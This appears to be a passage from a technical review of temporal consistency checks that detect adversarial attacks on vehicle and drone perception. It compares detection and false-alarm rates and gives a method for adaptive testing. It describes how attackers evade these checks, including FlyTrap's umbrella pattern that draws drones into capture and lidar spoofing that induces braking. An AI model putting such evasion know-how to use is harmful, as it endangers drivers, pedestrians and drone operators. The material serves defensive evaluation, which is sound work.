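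Muller and colleagues tested the system on driving and surveillance video. When attackers were unaware of the system, it detected 99.5% of attacks that altered the video directly and about 94% of attacks carried out physically. The false-alarm rate was 1.8% for driving video and 3.0% for surveillance video.

VOGUES raises an alarm whenever its two networks find different numbers of objects, so its false alarm rate in practice will depend on how many objects are in view. If the networks disagreed about one object in 100, independently, a scene with 20 objects would have an 18% chance of at least one disagreement. For example, if the pose network missed one pedestrian because of deep shadow, that could cause a false alarm.

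An attacker has to mislead both the tracker and the pose network to pass the check. Muller and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that moves the tracked box and the key points to match. Moving an entire body convincingly is difficult because some points, such as the head and neck, are harder to move than others. The resulting pose often looks unnatural, which the fourth step is meant to detect.

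Muller and colleagues report that an adaptive attack needs a perturbation 49.9% stronger than an attack that ignores VOGUES needs, and 30 times as strong as those used in earlier attacks on trackers. The first figure is a better measure of how much difficulty the check itself adds. The researchers concede that an attacker with no limit on the perturbation can always succeed.

VOGUES does not detect false objects. A realistic picture of a pedestrian, for example, has a head and limbs in the right places, so its bounding box matches its parts.

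### Predicting where lidar objects should be

An attacker can also make a lidar report an object that isn't there by sending it false laser reflections. Researchers have created false objects this way with up to 200 measured points. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes 3D-TC2, a check for these objects. It relies on the fact that a real car eight metres ahead was somewhere nearby a moment earlier.

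3D-TC2 uses a network called MotionNet to predict an overhead map of the current scene from the previous 20 lidar frames. Each small cell in the map is marked as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, other or background. An ordinary detector finds objects in the current frame, and 3D-TC2 lays each detected box over the map. If the most common category among the cells inside the box doesn't match the detector's label, 3D-TC2 raises an alarm. A false car that has just appeared should lie mostly on background cells.

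You et al. tested this on ten driving scenes from nuScenes. They inserted one false object in each of 362 frames, five to eight metres ahead of the car, and used two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. The table gives the share of false objects that 3D-TC2 caught among those that had fooled the detector.

| False object | With PointPillars | With SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| car | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% |
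| cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% |

Small objects are a problem for the check because MotionNet often fails to recognize them. The 95% for cyclists is also less reassuring than it looks, because the check would probably flag most real cyclists too. In the clean scenes, only 12 of the 989 cells inside nearby cyclists' boxes had the right category, compared with about 85% of cells for cars. You et al. do not give a separate false-alarm rate, but they report a combined measure of about 92% for recognizing real and false cars correctly.

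The check takes about 24 milliseconds per frame, including the networks, which is fast enough for driving. The main weakness of the test is that each false object lasted only one frame. The dataset has about 20 lidar frames a second, so after one second of continuous spoofing, all 20 frames in MotionNet's history would contain the false object. The network might then predict that the object will still be there.

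You et al. assume an attacker who knows how the check works, but leave continuous spoofing to later research. They also expect the check to miss an object that stays consistently hidden as the car approaches.

### A trained detector with three cameras

All the methods so far need labels, boxes or tracks. Some newer driving systems output none of these, because a single network turns the sensor data directly into a planned path or steering and braking commands. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for such systems that uses only the camera images.

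They first measured how much damage three kinds of attack could do to two driving systems in a simulator. One attack uses sound to disturb the camera's stabilizer and blur the image, another uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured strips, and the third alters pixels to make false objects appear. On one route, continuous blurring reduced the driving score of a system called Transfuser from 100 to 0.13. Blurring only every 11th frame, about twice a second, still reduced it to 36. A detector that reacts only when three of five frames look suspicious would never catch such widely spaced attacks, so a useful detector has to judge each frame quickly.

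AD² takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two moments 0.05 seconds apart. A neural network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One part of the detector then compares the three cameras with each other, and another compares the two moments. The detector outputs either "benign" or the name of one of the three attacks.

Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on 11,210 examples from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It classified every test example correctly, with no false alarms in 1,780 clean ones. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17%, which would mean two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second.

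The perfect score is also partly due to the test. AD² was tested on the same three attacks it was trained on, and each leaves a distinctive mark on the image. The detector could have learned to recognize blur or coloured strips in single frames without comparing them. CyberDet, a detector published in 2025, got 98.1% right on the same test. A simple measure of sharpness was enough to catch every blurred image.

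Sahu and colleagues also tried to detect unusual images with a method that wasn't trained on any attacks. It distinguished some of the blurred images from the clean ones but couldn't do so for the other two attacks. AD² might therefore have difficulty with an attack it wasn't trained on.

They did not test an adaptive attacker. They argue that such an attack would require very precise sound or radio signals, which background noise would disturb. This is plausible for the two attacks on the camera hardware, but the attacker creates the false objects by changing the image digitally, which does not involve this difficulty.

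### What each method compares and assumes

The detection rates above can't be used to rank the methods, because the researchers used different attacks and counted different things, such as frames, clips and objects. Each method's assumptions are a better guide to whether it suits a given threat.

| Method | What it compares | What it assumes about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| AdvIT | the model's outputs on the current frame and on predictions of it | the perturbation stops working when its pixels move |
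| Jia and colleagues | each frame's label with the labels on both sides | wrong labels occur singly, and often enough |
| ADAV | the detector's raw output now and half a second earlier | the first half-second is clean, and the patch takes effect suddenly |
| PercepGuard | an object's label with the shape and motion of its box | the attacker can't make the box move like the false label, or falsify the car's speed |
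| VOGUES | tracked boxes with visible parts, and the parts with their earlier motion | the attacker can't move the box and the parts together convincingly |
| 3D-TC2 | lidar detections with a map predicted from earlier frames | a false object appears suddenly, without a history |
| AD² | images from three cameras at two moments | the attack resembles one from training, and the attacker doesn't know about the detector |

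## Testing against attackers who know the check

A detection rate applies only to the attacks tested. If those attacks weren't designed to pass the check, the rate can fall sharply against one that is. PercepGuard, which compares an object's label with the way its bounding box moves, detected one attack on drones 61% of the time, but only 3% of the time after the attack's designers adapted it.

### Why a fixed threshold invites adaptation

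Most checks reduce the outputs in a window to a score s, which measures how badly they disagree, and raise an alarm when s exceeds a threshold τ. An adaptive attacker looks for the most harmful output that still satisfies

s ≤ τ

When a rule compares labels over time, a steady error scores s = 0 and passes at any threshold. Lowering the threshold τ therefore catches more accidental flicker but not a steady attack. GhostStripe, a 2024 attack on traffic-sign recognition, exploited this weakness by making the misreading stable over time. A stable misreading also gives a car that remembers signs time to store it.

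Rules about motion need a threshold above zero, since the boxes around real objects jitter, and the attacker can use whatever the threshold allows. If a check running at 10 frames a second accepts shifts of up to 0.3 metres per frame beyond the object's expected movement, an attacker can move the box 3 metres in one second, almost the width of a lane. Halving the threshold only doubles the time the attacker needs, and it adds false alarms. A cumulative sum of these shifts would catch the drift only if the expected position came from something outside the attacker's control, such as a second sensor.

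### Drones that follow a shrinking box

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on drones that follow a person at a fixed distance. These drones usually estimate the distance from the size of the person's bounding box. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person were walking away. The attack shrinks the box with a pattern printed on an umbrella, which can draw the drone close enough to catch with a net or by hand.

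Xie and colleagues used video with simulated umbrellas to test PercepGuard and VOGUES, which looks for body parts inside the tracked box. The table gives the average alarm rates for four trackers.

| Scene | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| person with an ordinary umbrella | no figure | 66.3% |
| FlyTrap, not adapted | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| FlyTrap, adapted to the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

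The adapted attack passes PercepGuard because the shrunken box keeps the proportions of a person. The alarm rate is 2.8%, only about two percentage points above the rate for normal tracking.

The result is weaker evidence about how well PercepGuard catches wrong labels, which is what Man and colleagues built it to do. In FlyTrap, the target is a person and is correctly labeled. Only the size of the box is wrong, and a small upright box fits the label well. Xie and colleagues also gave PercepGuard only the boxes, without the speed readings that had improved its results in a driving simulator. A direct measurement of distance would probably help most, because a box half as tall implies a person twice as far away, which the measurement could check.

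VOGUES still detected about half of the adapted attacks, but it raised more alarms for an ordinary umbrella. Loosening the threshold to accept umbrellas would probably make it miss many of the attacks it detected. The check could still be useful if the drone's only response were to stop coming closer, since a false alarm would then do little harm.

The VOGUES result is also less certain because Xie and colleagues tested a partly rebuilt version. They trained their own network to judge whether body parts move normally, because Muller and colleagues had not released theirs, and they adapted the system to follow one target instead of several.

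A third check, VisionGuard, looks for abrupt changes in the vehicle's own motion. FlyTrap evaded it at every threshold tried, including some at which normal tracking set off the alarm. This is plausible because the attack pulls the drone in smoothly, but the test consisted of one attacked flight and one normal flight in a simulator, each about 13 seconds long.

All the results for PercepGuard and VOGUES come from six videos of people and places that also appeared in the videos used to design the pattern. When both the person and the place were new, the unadapted attack's success score fell from 53.6% to 34.0%.

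Xie and colleagues also flew three commercial drones ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro came within nine metres of the attacker in six flights but never close enough to hit. The DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. These flights show that drones on sale are vulnerable, but the umbrella's pattern was not adapted to any consistency check. Nobody has yet shown that the adapted version works outdoors.

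### False motion under a correct label

An attack can also falsify an object's movement without changing its label. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed objects near a parked car so that a lidar detector got the car's position and heading slightly wrong. The software that forecasts other vehicles' paths then predicted that the parked car would pull out, and the self-driving car braked or changed lanes to avoid it.

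PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes (1%). The 400 were 100 driving scenes at four speeds each, so they are not independent. The attacker did not have to adapt to the check, because the detector kept labeling the car correctly and the box still looked like a car's.

Lou and colleagues then wrote a check for the property that their attack does disturb, the car's heading. A car can turn only as fast as its speed and steering allow. The largest possible change of heading between two frames is

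Δh_max = v Δt tan(θ_max) / L

where v is the car's speed, Δt the time between frames, θ_max the largest steering angle and L the distance between the axles. The check flags a scene if the heading changes by more than this in at least two frames. It then replaces the impossible values with predictions based on the car's earlier movement.

This check flagged 178 of the 400 scenes (44.5%) and reduced the share of scenes in which the parked car's predicted path crossed the self-driving car's planned path from 40% to 25%. Its limit on turning is loose. Lou and colleagues set L to 2.5 metres and θ_max to 1 radian (57 degrees), which lets a car at 5 m/s turn by 89 degrees in half a second. Most cars can't steer that sharply. Lowering θ_max to 35 degrees would reduce the permitted turn to 40 degrees and might catch more attacks, but it might also flag more ordinary errors in heading. Lou and colleagues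 don't report a false-alarm rate alongside the 44.5%, so it is hard to say how far the limit could be tightened.

The 44.5% was also measured against an attacker who didn't know about the check, because the attack was designed first. An attacker who knew about the heading limit could look for false positions that keep the heading plausible.

In trials with a real test car at 5 and 10 km/h, the attack changed the planned path by more than a metre in 18 of 20 passes. The trials are evidence that the attack works, but they did not test the two checks, which were run only on the dataset.

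### Brief attacks and slow drift

A brief attack can have a lasting effect on a tracker. In 2020, Yunhan Jia and others (a different team from Jia, Wei and Cao in the previous section) described tracker hijacking, in which a few altered frames send a track in a false direction. In *STILL CAMOUFLAGE, MOVING ILLUSION* (2026), Ju, Zhang and colleagues credit Yunhan Jia's team with the first study of attacks on trackers that follow several objects.

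The error outlasts the attack because the tracker predicts where each object will go next. Suppose three altered frames make a stationary car appear to move sideways at 1 m/s. When the attack stops, the real detection may be too far from the predicted box to match it. At 10 frames a second, a tracker that keeps unmatched tracks for nine frames will then keep the false track for another 0.9 seconds, and the track will drift another 0.9 metres.

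The false track looks smooth, so a check that uses only the tracker's output won't flag it. The evidence is in the detector's raw output, which shows a car where the old track has none.

In their own attack, Ju and colleagues put a fixed pattern on a vehicle. As another car drives past, it sees the pattern from a changing angle, and its estimate of the patterned vehicle's position drifts toward its own path. The average error was 0.12 metres in the first frame, 0.29 in the second and 0.52 in the third. If the frames were half a second apart, like the annotated frames in nuScenes, the error grew by less than half a metre a second. The drift would then be no faster than a normal lane change, so a rule against sudden jumps would probably miss it. But Ju and colleagues did not run a consistency check, and three frames are too few to show whether the drift would stay plausible for a whole pass.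 The error grew steadily across the three frames in only 71% of cases.

The false movement caused hard braking in 55.3% of tests with one set of driving software and 62.2% with another. The paper's headline figure of 87.5% comes from eight scenes with vans, which Ju and colleagues used both to design the pattern and to test it. That figure represents seven successes out of eight, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to nearly 100%. All the tests used dataset images and simulated driving decisions, with no real patterned vehicle. The attack depended heavily on knowing the detector. When Ju and colleagues tried a pattern on a different detector, the error in the third frame was at most 0.13 metres.

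### Systems with memory

Some newer trackers store information from several earlier frames inside the neural network. In *SEE NO EVIL*, Bouzidi, Liu and Al Faruque (2025) attacked two trackers that follow whatever matches a written description, such as "persons wearing pants". TransRMOT uses only the previous frame, while TempRMOT keeps a memory of eight frames.

The table shows results for one video and one description. The tracking score, HOTA, runs from 0 to 100 and combines how well a system finds objects with how well it keeps track of their identities. An immediate switch is an identity switch directly after the attack.

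| Attacked frames | Score, previous frame only | Score, eight-frame memory | Immediate switches, previous frame only | Immediate switches, eight-frame memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50.6 | 59.6 | 47.2% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 44.7 | 45.5 | 71.7% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 36.7 | 35.3 | 86.4% | 23.8% |

After one attacked frame, the longer memory prevented most of the immediate switches, but it helped the overall score less, as both trackers lost about a third of their original score. After five attacked frames, the two trackers scored almost the same. By then, five of the eight stored frames came from the attack, and each stays in memory until newer frames push it out. At 10 frames a second, the last one would remain for most of a second after the attack ended.

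Bouzidi and colleagues also varied the length of the memory. With two attacked frames, the score rose from 43.1 for a two-frame memory to 58.0 for an eight-frame memory. But the table above gives 45.5 for what appears to be the same eight-frame test, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers had full access to both trackers and altered the images digitally. They also simulated attacks on the camera with sound and electromagnetic signals, which did less damage than altering the pixels.

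### Attacks on temporal fusion

Temporal fusion has a similar weakness. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Polley et al., 2022) tested a detector that combines four frames taken half a second apart. A digital patch covering about 1% of the image lowered the detector's average precision for cars on KITTI from 74.8 to 13.6. Altering only some of the four frames was enough to fool it.

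Retraining the detector on attacked images raised its precision under the patch to 52.2 but lowered its precision on clean images to 66.5. The protection did not always extend to other attacks. On nuScenes, a detector retrained on images with adversarial noise scored 3.5 under a patch attack, while the original detector scored 6.2. A detector's good result against one type of attack is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against another.

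In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed clothing patterns to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted high above a road for many consecutive frames. In simulated video of a junction, their pattern increased the longest run of missed frames for the tracker DeepSORT from 10 to 74. An earlier pattern, AdvReal, reached 39.

Even so, AdvReal broke tracks more often, with a fragmentation score of 22.4 compared with 5.3 for AdvSerial and 3.3 without an attack. A flicker rule counts breaks, so it would probably raise fewer alarms for AdvSerial, even though that attack hides people for longer.

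Against Sparse4D-v3, a detector with temporal fusion, AdvSerial had a success rate of 65.8%. With no attack, the same measure was 36.0%, because the detector often fails on its own. AdvTshirt, an older pattern not designed for these long runs, reached 64.6%. Fusion did not stop either pattern, but AdvSerial's rate was only about one percentage point higher than AdvTshirt's. The test used a small sample of nuScenes.

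AdvSerial was also less steady in real clothing. The detector found people in 8.7% of cases when they stood still and 35.6% when they walked. At 25 frames a second, the rate for walking means about nine detections and 16 misses each second, which might well trigger a flicker rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that their attack avoids checks on an object's path, but they list such checks among the defences they have not yet tested.

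### What adaptation costs the attacker

Defenders can reply that adaptation takes effort and that an attacker has to fool more signals at once. The strongest supporting figure is from Muller and colleagues, who report that passing VOGUES takes a perturbation 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on trackers. Much of that gap may come from differences between the attacks, since the adaptive attack needed a perturbation 49.9% stronger than an attack on the same system that ignores VOGUES.

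Perturbation strength is a useful measure when the attacker has to keep the changes too small to notice. It matters much less for a printed umbrella, because the attacker can use a bold pattern as easily as a faint one. In a survey of 200 people by Xie and colleagues, only 5.9% found the FlyTrap pattern suspicious.

Adaptation also did little to reduce FlyTrap's effectiveness. Its success score is the share of frames in which the box shrinks enough, stays inside the umbrella and has high enough confidence, averaged over a range of thresholds. Across the four trackers, the score averaged 53.6% without adaptation, 57.3% after adaptation to PercepGuard and 48.0% after adaptation to VOGUES.

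These scores and the alarm rates let us estimate how often the attack succeeds without an alarm. If alarms are equally common in successful and unsuccessful frames, adaptation raises this rate from at most 21% to 56% for PercepGuard, and from at most 6% to 23% for VOGUES. VOGUES resisted the adaptive attack better, which supports the claim that more signals make an attack harder. Xie and colleagues attribute its remaining alarms to the difficulty of fooling the additional object detector in every frame and video.

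The umbrella gives the attacker an unusual advantage, however, because it can cover most or all of the person the drone is following. A patch on the back of a car leaves the wheels, outline and surrounding road visible. FlyTrap's low detection rates on drones and VOGUES's resistance on road video may therefore not carry over to the other setting.

An additional signal helps most if it doesn't depend on the same model. AdvSerial suppresses detections, so it had almost no effect on SiamRPN++, a tracker that follows a target by its appearance and doesn't use a detector. The attack's success rate against SiamRPN++ was 6.2%, compared with 4.6% for ordinary clothing. FlyTrap, however, fooled trackers of this type directly. A system that compared the outputs of both types of tracker would force the attacker to defeat both, although a pattern designed against both might still succeed.

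Attacks are also less effective when the attacker doesn't know the model. FlyTrap patterns designed for one tracker had average success scores of 4% to 13% on the others. But defenders can't count on such attacks to fail, because one of these patterns fooled all three commercial drones, whose software Xie and colleagues could not inspect.

Few of these results have been tested independently. PercepGuard has been tested the most, by the teams behind PhySense, FlyTrap and the lidar attack. Its detection rate ranged from 95.9% for wrong labels to 1% for false motion, so the rate for each type of attack is more useful than an average. The only outside test of VOGUES described here used the partly rebuilt version. The attack results all come from the teams that designed the attacks, who had good reason to choose settings in which the attacks worked.

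### How to run an adaptive test

The tester should first write down what the attacker knows and can change. Xie et al. and Lou et al. both assume that the attacker fully knows the attacked model, because an attacker can buy the same product and reverse-engineer it. For a consistency check, full knowledge includes the rule, the threshold and the length of the window. The tester should also set limits on what the attacker can alter, such as a patch of a certain size, or the camera but not the lidar. Running the test once with an attacker who is unaware of the check and once with a fully informed one shows how much of the detection rate depends on the attacker's ignorance.

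Next, the tester optimises the attack against the model and the check together. In general form, the search minimises

A + λC

where A measures how far the model's output is from the attacker's goal, C measures how far the check's score exceeds its threshold, and λ sets the balance between them. If λ is too small, the attack works but sets off alarms. If it is too large, the attack passes the check but does no harm. The tester should try a range of values and count a success only when the attack works and the check stays silent.

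A weak search for attacks can make a check look strong. To rule this out, the tester can switch off the check and confirm that the same search then succeeds. The tester can also remove the limit on the attack's strength. If the attack still fails, the fault is probably in the search.

The tester should set the threshold on clean recordings before running any attack, and keep the false-alarm rate the same in every comparison. The clean recordings should include harmless things that resemble the attack, such as ordinary umbrellas. The tester should also express the rate in alarms per hour. If the drone tests' false-alarm rates apply to single decisions and a system makes ten decisions a second, PercepGuard's 0.7% comes to about 250 false alarms an hour and VOGUES's 3.7% to about 1,300. If their thresholds were set to allow only one false alarm an hour, both would detect fewer attacks than the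 table shows.

Results per frame can also mislead, so the test should cover whole encounters, from the moment the target comes into view until the danger has passed. Take PercepGuard's 2.8% again and suppose an encounter has 100 decisions. If alarms were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.028)¹⁰⁰ = 94%

which makes the check look excellent. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, half of all harmless encounters would contain an alarm too. If the alarms instead come in clusters, far fewer encounters of either kind would contain one. Only a count of real encounters can settle which is closer to the truth.

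If the first alarm sounds after the drone has flown into the net, it should count as a miss. Some encounters should begin with the attack already in view, because a check that compares new frames with old ones may need its first frames to be free of the attack. Others should continue after the attack ends, to measure how long corrupted frames affect a system with memory.

The last stage is physical trials of the adapted attack. They should use people, places, speeds and lighting that the attack's designers did not use, since FlyTrap's success score fell by more than a third with new people in new places. A small number of trials leaves the success rate uncertain. Ten attempts without a success are consistent with a true rate of up to 31%, and the lidar attack's 18 successes in 20 passes are consistent with a rate of 68% to 99%. The tester should also publish the complete check, including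 its trained networks and thresholds, so that other teams can attack the original instead of a reconstruction.
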